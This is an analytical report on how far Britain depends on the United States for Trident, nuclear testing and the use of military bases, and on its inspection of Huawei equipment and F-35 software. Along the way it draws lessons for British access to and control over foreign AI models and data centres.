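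According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025), the current division of labour will continue when Dreadnought submarines replace the Vanguard class in the 2030s.

| Part of the system | British share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | BAE Systems builds them at Barrow; Rolls-Royce makes the reactors | Propulsion technology; parts for the missile compartment, a joint design for both navies' new submarines |
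| Missiles | Buys title to part of a shared stock | Lockheed Martin makes and services them |
| Warheads | The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains them | Some non-nuclear parts, and the aeroshells that protect them on re-entry |
| Test firings | The crew and submarine | The range off Florida |
| Order to fire | The prime minister | None |

British submarines collect missiles from the shared stock at Kings Bay, a US Navy base in Georgia, then sail to the Clyde in Scotland, where the Royal Navy fits the British warheads. The researcher Nick Ritchie put Britain's share at 58 missiles and said it does not own any individual missile, in evidence that an MP read to the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, 2014). The arrangement is a bit like a bank deposit, where the customer owns a sum but not particular banknotes. The missiles have to go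 back to the United States for maintenance every few years, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025).

This arrangement is cheap for what it provides. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe told Congress in April 2026 that the US Navy buys for Britain on its own contracts and on the same terms it gets itself (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Both countries gain from larger orders, but Britain gains much more, because it would otherwise need a missile industry to supply four submarines.

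British warheads also contain American parts, although the design is British and AWE can judge for itself whether the warhead works. The United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons between 2020 and 2023, according to Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Information Service* (2024), a disarmament group's summary of a research briefing.

Britain can fire its missiles without American approval. The prime minister gives the order, and the submarine's crew checks that it is genuine. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a "two-man rule" under which a senior deputy must join the prime minister in sending the order. The crew needs no American code, and the missile steers by its own instruments and by sighting stars, so the United States could not stop it by switching off a satellite signal. When an MP told the Commons in February 2026 that Trident "cannot be launched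 without US approval", the minister rightly rejected the claim, as Westminster Brief recorded.

### How long the force would last without American help

The best-known estimate comes from the Trident Commission's July 2014 report. According to a news article archived by News Sniffer, the commission wrote that the British force would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years" if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely.

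The Trident Commission's members were well placed to judge. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* lists two former defence secretaries, one Labour and one Conservative, and a former head of the armed forces. BASIC, the think tank that set up the commission, favours disarmament. But BBC News' *Keeping Trident nuclear weapons 'in UK's national interest'* (2014) reported that the commission recommended keeping nuclear weapons, so the commission had no obvious motive to make the force look weaker than it was.

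UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* gives a very different figure, arguing that the system would take "several years, perhaps a decade or more" to lose its operational independence, because Britain has its own spare parts, trained people and maintenance facilities.

The maintenance cycle suggests that missiles already on British submarines would not all become useless within months. But any missile in Georgia on the day of a breach would be in American hands, whatever Britain's legal claim to it. Britain has only four submarines and needs one at sea at all times, so it would have little slack once missiles or parts began to run out. Britain might therefore still have a few missiles that would probably fire years after a breach, but its ministers might much sooner be unable to vouch for an unbroken patrol. The two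 estimates may differ partly because one is based on working missiles and the other on reliable patrols.

British governments prefer to talk about launch authority. In November 2024 an MP asked what the government was doing to reduce reliance on the United States for testing, maintaining and replacing missiles. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, replied that the deterrent was "completely operationally independent" and that buying American parts made it much cheaper, as UK Defence Journal reported. Both statements are true, but they don't answer the MP's question about reducing reliance on American supply.

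### Testing in someone else's desert

Britain also came to depend on the United States for a place to test its warheads. It had exploded its early bombs in Australia and the Pacific. After an international pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, Macmillan asked Kennedy for use of the underground test site in Nevada, and let the Americans use Christmas Island for atmospheric tests. Britain held 24 tests in Nevada between March 1962 and November 1991. It held none from 1966 to 1973 and resumed testing with the work on Chevaline.

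In September 1992 Congress voted to suspend American nuclear tests for nine months and to allow only a few after that. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 2 October. John Major's government had wanted to continue testing, but it could not block the law and had no other test site. The law let the president give Britain some of the few remaining tests, but Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and Britain never tested again.

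No treaty stopped Britain from testing in 1992, since it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996. It had used the American test site for thirty years but had no right to a 25th test there. In principle it could have prepared a new site, but the expense and the protests would have been enormous, and a break with Washington over testing could also have put its access to American missiles at risk.

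Britain did keep its laboratory, AWE, whose main site is at Aldermaston in Berkshire. The Ministry of Defence says AWE has about 9,500 staff, including 3,800 scientists and engineers. It had the measurements from its past tests and people who knew how to interpret them. To check a warhead without a nuclear explosion, scientists set off ordinary explosives around a mock-up of its core and take X-ray images as the metal is crushed and flows like a liquid. They then compare the images with a computer model's predictions. If the model also reproduces the old test results, they have good reason to trust it on a new design, although nobody can confirm its predictions with a full test.

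Some of this work no longer depends on the United States. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain and France jointly run EPURE, a facility near Dijon where each country carries out these experiments to inform its own models. A British-supplied machine there produced its first X-rays in November 2024. EPURE gives British scientists another place to work, but it would not replace American help with missiles.

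The laboratory also gives the Americans a reason to cooperate. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior defence official, told a House of Lords committee that each side's scientists bring fresh perspectives to the other's problems (International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024)). When Lord Boateng pressed him, he accepted that each country subsidised the other to some extent and that the net benefit went to Britain, though he could not put a figure on it. Boateng asked what would happen under a president who objected to that balance, and Pitt-Rashid said that would be a matter for future negotiation.

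### A treaty without an expiry date

Article III bis of the 1958 agreement covers transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. It was the only part that was not permanent, and the two governments had recently been renewing it every ten years. An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 removed its end date, as IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains. The amendment came into force that November.

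Each renewal had given Washington a chance to refuse or to ask for something in return, so removing the requirement probably strengthened Britain's position. It also ended a regular occasion for Parliament to examine the treaty. Pitt-Rashid first described many of the changes as "housekeeping", then withdrew the word when peers objected to its use for a loss of scrutiny. He conceded that keeping the ten-year review would be no great disadvantage for Britain, but expected the Americans to react badly if the change did not go ahead. The government has since promised to report to Parliament on the agreement every ten years.

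A permanent treaty can still be hard to enforce. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the amendment confirms that the two governments will settle disagreements only by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. If the United States stopped supplying parts, Britain's legal remedy would be consultation with the United States. Chatham House considers the agreement difficult to terminate, but warns that a president could ignore it, or threaten to, as leverage.

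### A British warhead in an American shell

Britain is designing a new warhead, Astraea. The government calls it "sovereign" and says Britain is developing it "in parallel" with an American warhead, the W93, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Both warheads will use the same American re-entry body, the Mk7, a cone-shaped shell that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. A warhead has to match its shell in size, weight and balance, so British designers depend on a programme that Congress funds and could cancel. Wolfe told Congress that developing the Mk7 was "critical" to the British warhead.

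This explains why Britain lobbied for an American weapon. In April 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, urged members of Congress in a letter to fund the W93. House appropriators left the money out of their bill that summer, but the final budget included it. The letter may have made little difference, since the US Navy and the White House also wanted the programme, but Britain's "sovereign" warhead still depended on a vote in Congress.

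The dependence will probably last for decades. In December 2025 Astraea was still in its concept phase, and the government was withholding its cost, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The Dreadnought submarines will at first carry the current version of Trident, which should remain usable into the 2040s. The United States cannot practically make more of these missiles because some parts are obsolete, and it plans to introduce a successor in 2039. The new submarines would probably outlast the current missile, according to a parliamentary report summarised by UK Parliament (2009).

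Wolfe said that the US Navy had not taken delivery of a complete new aeroshell since the 1980s and that only a small group of specialists still had the skill to make one. A shortage of these specialists would delay Britain even if the US government wanted to help.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Britain physically possesses the missiles on its submarines, so their closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model on a British machine. Britain does not possess the closed models it most wants to test.

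A Trident missile can also serve for decades, whereas developers replace their best AI models within months. If an American company gave Britain a permanent copy of its strongest model and then refused all further help, the copy would keep working, but within a year British officials would be studying a model that was no longer at the frontier. A stockpile would therefore give Britain much less time in AI than it does in nuclear weapons. Even on the Trident Commission's pessimistic estimate, ministers would have longer to respond to the loss of American support for Trident than to the loss of an online AI service.

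Unlike an AI developer, Lockheed Martin cannot decide by itself to stop servicing British missiles, because it works for the US Navy under an agreement between two governments. To keep using an AI model, Britain has to stay on good terms with both the developer and the American government. However, the risk of losing customers may give the developer a reason to resist an order from Washington, and Britain had no supplier in that position in 1962.

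The Soviet threat gave Britain and the United States a common purpose, and the Russian threat still largely does. British warheads aimed at Moscow add to the American deterrent, whereas a British safety test might delay an American product, which the developer or the White House may not want. British and American interests overlap more when the danger is that a terrorist could use a model to make a weapon, and less when testers find that a profitable model needs more work before release.

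The history of nuclear testing is the part of the comparison that applies best to AI. Britain lost access to the Nevada test site because of an American domestic decision, and its own scientists kept the work going. The AI Security Institute would likewise keep its staff, methods and test questions if companies closed their models to it. Its old results would lose value faster than AWE's, because a new AI model can differ from the last in ways that a familiar type of warhead does not. Skilled staff therefore cannot fully replace access. They are still worth paying for, because an American developer might want their help and because Britain could resume testing quickly if access returned.

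Skybolt shows the risk of relying on a promise to share a product that the supplier may stop making. Partial independence also carries a risk, as Chevaline showed. A government that built its own system on top of a foreign model might end up paying alone to maintain that model after the developer had moved on to a newer one. This does not rule out national projects, but any comparison should include the cost of later upgrades as well as the first version.

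### The four questions

Britain's rights are in writing, and they have bound the United States in practice for more than sixty years, under presidents of both parties. The strongest is the Nassau exception, because Britain can use it without asking the United States. The rights to supply are weaker because, although the treaties oblige the Americans to cooperate, no outside body could make a president comply.

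Nobody in Washington can switch off a missile on a British submarine at sea. The United States could immediately withhold the missiles in Georgia and stop servicing the rest, and the effect would build up over months or years. That would give Britain time to negotiate, but hardly enough to build a replacement.

Britain's alternatives to relying on the United States are poor and would take a long time to improve. Chatham House lists three realistic ones: building missiles at home, working with France, or a wider European arrangement. France makes its own submarine missiles, but Britain has designed its new submarines around Trident. British politicians have nevertheless become more interested in alternatives. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee on national security called for less nuclear dependence on the United States (Middle East Eye (2026)), and its chairman, Matt Western, wanted "a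 clear plan to move away from some areas of strategic reliance" (The National's *Live updates* (2026)). Admiral Lord West, a former head of the navy, has argued that Britain must prepare in case it has to operate without American support (Forces News' *Nato faces risk of nuclear gap if US support wanes*).

Britain has never fired a nuclear weapon in war, so nobody knows what would happen if it did so against American wishes. The nuclear relationship has survived lesser disagreements. Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam in the 1960s, and the Polaris programme still went ahead. When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, Britain at first refused it the use of British bases, which angered President Donald Trump, according to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026). Less than two months later, Wolfe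 still told Congress that his command would "nurture and safeguard" the nuclear relationship with Britain.

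## Can a host country veto what a foreign power does from its soil?

In January 1948, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb. That summer, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, American bombers arrived in eastern England on a supposedly temporary deployment, and American forces have stayed since. British governments then bargained for a narrower right, covering only what the United States could do from British airfields. The bases are the closest precedent for an American-run data centre on British land, because in both cases foreigners run equipment on land the host governs.

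### What "joint decision" means

Truman privately promised to consult Attlee about using the atomic bomb anywhere, but Eisenhower declined to renew that promise in 1953. The understanding about American bases in Britain lasted much longer. The two governments reached it in October 1951, and Macmillan later told Parliament that it "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 1957). Truman and Churchill confirmed it publicly in a communiqué of January 1952 (Truman Library, 1952). It made emergency use of the bases "a matter for joint decision", which the two governments would reach "in the light of the circumstances" they then faced.

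On the plain reading, a joint decision needs both governments to agree, so either can refuse. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, took this view in Washington, speaking of a "commitment for prior agreement", according to an American record in the National Security Archive. The motion in UK Parliament's *Use of UK bases by the United States and international law* (2026), which 46 MPs signed, still treats the communiqué as requiring explicit British authorisation.

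The other reading relies on the closing words about circumstances. If Soviet missiles were minutes away, there might be no time for a telephone call, and the president would decide alone. The National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005) calls these words an escape clause and shows that American presidents never accepted a veto over a rapid response to sudden attack, even when the responding forces were based in Britain.

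British ministers avoided the question in public. In December 1951 an MP asked Churchill whether the American bombers would have to leave if the United States entered a war Britain wanted to avoid. Churchill only recited the formula (Hansard 1951). Macmillan later said the formula was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, *United States Bases United Kingdom*). But when an MP asked him about American bombers on fifteen-minute alert, he replied that the understanding did not cover the forces' state of readiness (Hansard 1957).

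In June 1958 the American diplomat Robert Murphy and the British diplomat Sir Patrick Dean agreed on a secret procedure. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) required the two leaders to speak personally before committing nuclear forces in Britain to an attack. If radar showed an attack coming, however, the American commander could launch the bombers before the leaders spoke. The bombers would fly towards their targets but go no further than a set line without further orders, so the joint decision covered only whether they crossed it. The United States also kept the right to withdraw its aircraft from Britain and redeploy them.

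The same problem of geography arose with American Polaris submarines, which could escape Britain's veto over launches by sailing out to sea. When the submarines came to Holy Loch, Macmillan wanted a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of Britain. Eisenhower agreed to seek consent for launches inside British territorial waters, but beyond them he promised only "every possible step to consult", as the National Security Archive recounts.

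The formula therefore gave Britain something close to a right of consent when Washington had time to plan an operation, but only a hope of being consulted in a surprise nuclear attack. No such attack happened, so the dispute over the wording remains unresolved.

### A British key, and no British key

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain also had a physical veto over the use of 60 American-made Thor missiles. The Royal Air Force operated them, but American law required Americans to keep custody of the warheads, so each launch site had a dual-key system. A British officer turned one key to start the firing sequence, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. If the British officer refused, the president could not fire the missile through American forces alone.

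American crews operated the nuclear-armed cruise missiles that arrived at Greenham Common, in Berkshire, in November 1983, and Britain held no key that could block a launch. Britain could have had a dual-key system if it had bought the missiles, but Margaret Thatcher's government decided against the expense. It relied instead on the joint-decision formula, and Thatcher maintained that no missile could be fired without the prime minister's agreement.

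She may well have been right about what an American president would have done. But a British refusal at Greenham would have worked only if the president respected it and passed it down the American chain of command. Opponents of the missiles had good reason to want a key, because a disagreement that made Britain need a veto might also have made the president less willing to honour it.

The British government could ask for a key to a model in a British data centre too. The servers could be set up so that they can't decrypt the weights until a British official releases a code. This would give Britain a real veto over that copy of the model, but no control over a copy in Virginia. A Thor missile could not have reached Moscow from Virginia, but a model there can serve customers in London.

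### The 1973 war and the 1986 raid

In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, ordered a halt to intelligence cooperation with Britain. He was angry that Edward Heath's government preferred to consult its new European partners before Washington. The halt came before the Arab-Israeli war that October, so it was not a punishment for what Britain did in the war, as people sometimes describe it.

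When the Yom Kippur War began, Heath declared Britain neutral and barred American spy flights from a British base in Cyprus, according to Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*. His government also refused to let the Americans resupply Israel from British bases and restricted Blackbird reconnaissance flights from Britain. Mosaic's *Britain's Betrayal of Israel during the Yom Kippur War and Its Consequences* (2020), which is fiercely critical of Heath, cites historians who believe the restrictions put the American aircraft at great risk. The Americans flew Blackbirds from New York State instead, refuelling them in the air, and sent supplies to Israel through the Portuguese Azores.

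Accounts differ on how much the cut in intelligence sharing hurt. The book *A strained partnership* describes both intelligence and nuclear cooperation as suspended, and finds that American pressure worked better on Heath than on his successor, Harold Wilson. Middle East Eye reports that the American intelligence agencies largely ignored Kissinger's order. Both could be right if the order stopped some exchanges while officials who needed each other's material quietly continued the rest.

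Late in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Nixon put American forces worldwide on nuclear alert without telling Britain, which angered Prime Minister Edward Heath, according to The Irish Times' *Heath angry at Nixon over nuclear threat to Soviets*. Macmillan had conceded in 1957 that the United States could do this. Britain had a say over attacks from its bases, but not over an alert that could make those bases a target.

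In April 1986 Ronald Reagan asked Thatcher to let American bombers based in Britain attack Libya, which he blamed for a bombing in Berlin that had killed American soldiers. She questioned him about the targets and the legal case, then agreed to strikes she could justify as self-defence against terrorism. France and Spain refused to let the bombers fly over their territory, so the bombers took a longer route over the Atlantic. The raid was unpopular in Britain, but Thatcher's support helped Reagan persuade the Senate that summer to approve a treaty that made it easier to extradite suspected Irish terrorists. About five weeks after the raid, a defence minister answered a question about weapons based in Britain by quoting the 1952 communiqué again (Hansard, 1986).

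### Permission to strike Iran

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without using British bases. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role* reports that Britain knew beforehand but received no request to use Diego Garcia, its island territory in the Indian Ocean with a large American base. The bombers instead flew a round trip of about 37 hours from Missouri. Because Britain received no request that it could refuse, the episode is not evidence that it has a veto.

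The following February, Keir Starmer's government refused to let the United States launch its first strikes on Iran from Diego Garcia or RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire. The war began anyway, without the use of either base. On 1 March, after Iran had attacked several Gulf states, the government agreed to a second US request. It let American aircraft fly from the bases to destroy Iranian missiles in storage and in their launchers, which Starmer (2026) described in *PM statement on Iran* as a "limited defensive purpose".

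The written conditions were strict. American aircraft could attack only missile facilities that Iran used against countries "not previously involved in the conflict", so they could not fly from Britain to protect Israel or even American troops. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) argues that nobody could reliably sort Iranian launch sites by their past and future targets. When an MP later asked how the government monitored American use of the bases, the minister repeated the conditions and described no monitoring process (Parallel Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

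The limits probably still had some effect. In RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), airpower researcher Christoph Bergs expected them to keep the number of flights from Britain modest. But within three weeks Britain had extended the permission to cover strikes on missile sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to New Kerala's *UK Greenlights US Use of Bases to Strike Iranian Missile Sites* (2026). In April, TRT World relayed a press report that Britain would refuse to support strikes on bridges and power plants, though Washington had not asked for such support. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July, kept the "defensive" permission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

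Britain used its right in 2026 mainly to control its own part in the war. It stayed out of an attack that its lawyers reportedly considered illegal and set terms for joining in later, but it did not prevent the attack. That kind of veto is useful to a government worried about legal responsibility, but much less useful against a dangerous AI model. If the model helps someone build a weapon, Britons are in as much danger whether it runs in Texas or Slough.

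### What Australia gets at Pine Gap

Australia has a different arrangement for Pine Gap, a satellite surveillance base near Alice Springs that it runs jointly with the United States. Australian governments say that everything there happens with their "full knowledge and concurrence". The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) discusses a 2013 statement in which Stephen Smith, then defence minister, explained the principle. Full knowledge meant a detailed understanding of what the base could do and how that served Australia's interests. Concurrence meant approving the presence of a capability or function, but not necessarily each task the Americans used it for.

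This gives Australia more continuous information than Britain seems to get about American flights, because Australians work inside the base. But Australia's approval is general, whereas British ministers say they consider permissions case by case. Declassified Australia's *THE MYTH OF A 'JOINT' PINE GAP* (2026) argues that ministers use the phrase to suggest control they lack. The public cannot easily check this, because secrecy limits briefings on the most sensitive work to relatively few people, as Pyne acknowledged as defence minister in *Ministerial Statement* (2019). The Guardian reported that after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Australian ministers refused to say whether the Americans had used Pine Gap.

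Applied to AI, the Australian approach would put British staff inside a data centre, where they would know which models ran and for what general purposes. That would be useful because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. It would not let Britain approve or refuse each use, and Britain would learn little from it about models running elsewhere.

### When a site is hard to replace

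Britain has powers over planning and grid connections, and it can also use safety law against a data centre. An inspector can halt work that endangers people on the site, but a court would probably overturn a fire-safety order if a minister's real reason for seeking it was a model's behaviour. A proposed power to shut down data centres could remove that legal obstacle, but the developer could still run the model abroad, as in the Slough case.

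Military forces move too, though more slowly. All the American bombers at Fairford had gone home by early October 2026 (Allison, 2026, *American bomber fleet departs Britain*). In November at least nine refuelling aircraft and three Ospreys left RAF Mildenhall, reportedly because of an Iranian threat (Cole, 2026, *US rushes 24 military aircraft from UK bases*). The refuelling aircraft went to Germany (The National, 2026, *US pulls aircraft from second UK airbase 'over Iran threat'*). A developer that already has copies of its model in several countries does not need to move it, but does need spare chips at another site.

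Some military sites are very hard to replace. Heavy bombers based on Diego Garcia can reach the Middle East and much of Asia, and the Indian Ocean has few other suitable islands. Pine Gap needs a line of sight to its satellites, and its position deep in the Australian interior makes it hard for foreign ships to intercept the signals. But new technology can make even a valuable site unnecessary. The United States closed its Holy Loch base in 1992 because submarines with the longer-range Trident missile no longer needed a Scottish port.

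A data centre is hard to replace when its owner has no spare capacity elsewhere. During a worldwide shortage of chips or electricity, for example, a British closure might slow a service or force the developer to ration it. A very large training run would also be hard to move, because the developer would have to save its progress and find another cluster of similar size. Customers who must keep their data in Britain would struggle to switch too, but a closure would hurt them at least as much as the developer.

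None of these conditions gives Britain much leverage at present. It has around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, and as far as the public evidence shows, no leading developer depends on British sites the way the US military depends on Diego Garcia. If one company put a large share of its capacity in Britain, a threat to close the site would carry more weight, and Britain's scarce land and electricity would be worth more in negotiations. The company would presumably foresee this, and might ask for guarantees before building or put its most important work elsewhere.

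### The four questions

Britain's right to a joint decision is set out in a published communiqué, and new presidents and prime ministers routinely reaffirmed the related secret understandings during the Cold War. The right has no clear basis in statute, and when an MP asked for one in February 2026, the minister named none, according to Parallel Parliament. The United States has still asked permission for major operations from British soil, and when Britain refused over Iran, it started the war without the British bases.

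Britain could immediately stop the launch of a Thor missile because a British officer held one of the keys. At Greenham Common, Britain could stop a launch only if the Americans obeyed its refusal. When a host country refuses a planned air operation, the refusal takes effect before the aircraft leave, but the United States can move them to another country within days.

If a host refused, the United States could usually turn to aircraft carriers, other host countries or long flights from home, though each made an operation slower or more expensive. Britain had no comparable substitute for American protection, so its prime ministers had reason to refuse rarely and to set conditions instead.

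The consequences of refusing are hard to measure. Trump said he was "very disappointed" in Starmer, according to AJ Bell's *UK's Keir Starmer in row with Donald Trump over Iran strikes decision*. He also withdrew his support for Britain's plan to hand sovereignty over Diego Garcia to Mauritius and lease the base back. Vibe 107.6's *UK has not agreed to let US strike Iran from British bases* relayed a report that the refusal had caused this. But Trump had already attacked the plan in January, according to Chatham House's *US military base on Diego Garcia* (2026), so the refusal may have been only part of the reason. Agreeing had consequences too, since Iran called the wider permission "participation in aggression" and the bases in England came under threat.

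## How closely has Britain been allowed to inspect foreign technology it buys?

British ministers set conditions on American flights in 2026 but did not describe any way to check that the crews followed them. In two large purchases of foreign technology, Britain asked to see how the product worked. For at least ten years, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei let vetted British engineers study its source code. The United States promised that Britain could operate and upgrade the F-35 fighter aircraft, but kept control of the aircraft's source code.

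### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

In the mid-2000s BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei to supply equipment for a major network upgrade. Vodafone, EE, O2 and other operators later bought from Huawei too. Security officials worried that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on British traffic or disrupt the networks. Huawei and the British government agreed on safeguards in 2010, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

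Huawei owned, ran and fully funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The staff worked for Huawei, but they had to be British nationals with the security clearance that intelligence officers hold. Their main duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where the centre's managing director had worked for 40 years. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

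Parliament's intelligence committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves", as ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013) reported. It wanted GCHQ to take over. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, rejected this in the UK Government's review *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that only Huawei employees could get full access to the company's code and engineers, because Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

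Darroch instead gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff and recommended an Oversight Board to check the centre's work. GCHQ chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and had the final word in any disagreement. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young examined whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with budgets, hiring or deliveries, and reported no major concerns. The best answer to the committee's objection came later, when the centre's staff produced findings that badly damaged the reputation of Huawei, their employer.

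### Was the inspected code the code in use?

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs. An inspector can learn about a piece of equipment by reading source code only if that code produced the binary inside it. The Banbury engineers therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence". They would compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary that Huawei had released in China. The two files could differ as long as the engineers could explain every difference.

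In 2017 the board found that Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only part of the source code, and that Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei resent all the code that year, ahead of the deadline. Every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), so earlier evaluations must have missed some code.

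The second problem was harder to fix. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source. After a great deal of work, the engineers rebuilt one of four test products. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explained that no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) described each match as a special project, when a well-run company would produce one routinely. In 2020 Huawei provided eight more builds that met the test, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

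Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, which might still be full of mistakes.

### What the inspectors found and what Huawei fixed

The Oversight Board had been satisfied in 2015 and again in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Its verdict worsened as the centre examined more products and understood them better.

| Report | Verdict | Progress |
|---|---|---|
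| 2015 and 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Product evaluations doubled from five in 2014 to ten in 2015 |
| 2017 | Incomplete code and unreliable builds limit what inspectors can promise | Huawei agrees to send the code again |
| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | Full code delivered; one test product rebuilt |
| 2019 | "Limited assurance" | "No material progress" on the faults of 2018 |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance" | Eight builds verified; some faults fixed |
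| 2021 | No overall improvement in software quality | Huawei fixes all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020 |

"Limited assurance" meant that officials could not promise to control the long-term risks. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults in 2018. In one version of the software for 4G mobile masts, the engineers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption component, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, but that release still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also given some unsafe commands the names of safe ones, which made the code look better than it was.

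The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that now dealt with Huawei, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. Guo Ping, Huawei's rotating chairman, went further and claimed that the board had confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden ways into the equipment (Huawei, 2019). The evidence did not support this. The NCSC's opinion covered only the faults that the inspectors had found, and the inspectors could not yet match most of the code they had read to the equipment in use. The equipment also had so many ordinary mistakes to exploit that an attacker would hardly have needed a backdoor.

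Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it wrote software. The board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities". Huawei was better at repairing particular faults. But when it fixed critical flaws that the centre had found in its broadband equipment in 2019, it introduced another major one, and the NCSC made it rewrite the code. Huawei and the operators also worked on replacing or updating a very large number of circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. By the start of 2021, about a quarter of the boards remained.

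Inspection got specific faults in British networks fixed, but it did not change Huawei's general standards. Britain was probably too small a customer to change them, since Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013.

### How American rules ended the arrangement

On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei stay in Britain's new 5G mobile networks, despite two years of "limited assurance". It barred the company from the networks' sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Ministers in effect accepted badly made equipment because British engineers knew its flaws.

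The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted American companies from supplying it. Huawei began replacing American parts, and the NCSC at first thought that it and the Banbury centre could cope with the changes. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to foreign factories, which now needed an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used American chipmaking tools or software. Huawei relied on Taiwanese factories that used both, so it would have to redesign its products around other chips.

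This undermined the British safeguards because the inspectors' knowledge came from the old designs. They had already warned that products with substitute parts would take more work to analyse, and that they might have to examine fewer of them. The NCSC now advised that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some future products. On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had, as Baker McKenzie recorded.

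The January and July 2020 decisions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to estimates in Johnston (2020), *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. Some Conservative MPs wanted Huawei's equipment removed sooner. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, replied that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of "actual disruption to mobile telephone networks" (Dowden (2020), in *2020 Statement on Huawei*).

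RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* argues that the technical advice changed because of doubts about Huawei's ability to supply equipment, and that officials had not revised their view of China's intentions. This explains the ban on new purchases well. It is a weaker explanation for removing equipment that the inspectors already understood, although old equipment also needs spare parts and updates. Pressure from Washington and the government's own MPs probably affected the decision to remove it.

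American law also hampered the inspectors. Because HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, it was on the Entity List too, which delayed or blocked some purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, which the board called the only way to keep it going. British officials had spent a decade building a working relationship with Huawei, and the United States made much of it useless in two months without needing Britain's agreement.

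### The F-35 and "operational sovereignty"

Britain had a stronger position in the F-35 programme than any other foreign buyer. It was the only top-tier partner and had committed $2 billion to development in 2001, according to BBC News' *US and UK clash over fighter jet* (2006). British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value. Britain planned to buy 150 F-35s, many for two new aircraft carriers.

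Much of the aircraft's ability to fight depends on software. British commanders might need to fit a new missile, or program the aircraft to recognise an enemy radar they had just encountered, and they did not want to wait for an American company to do it. Some also feared the Americans could leave the aircraft "switched off" without warning, as The Washington Times (2006) put it.

On 14 March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a Senate committee that without the technology "we will not be able to purchase these aircraft". Australia made the same threat, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. British officials had orders to draw up alternatives (Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout*).

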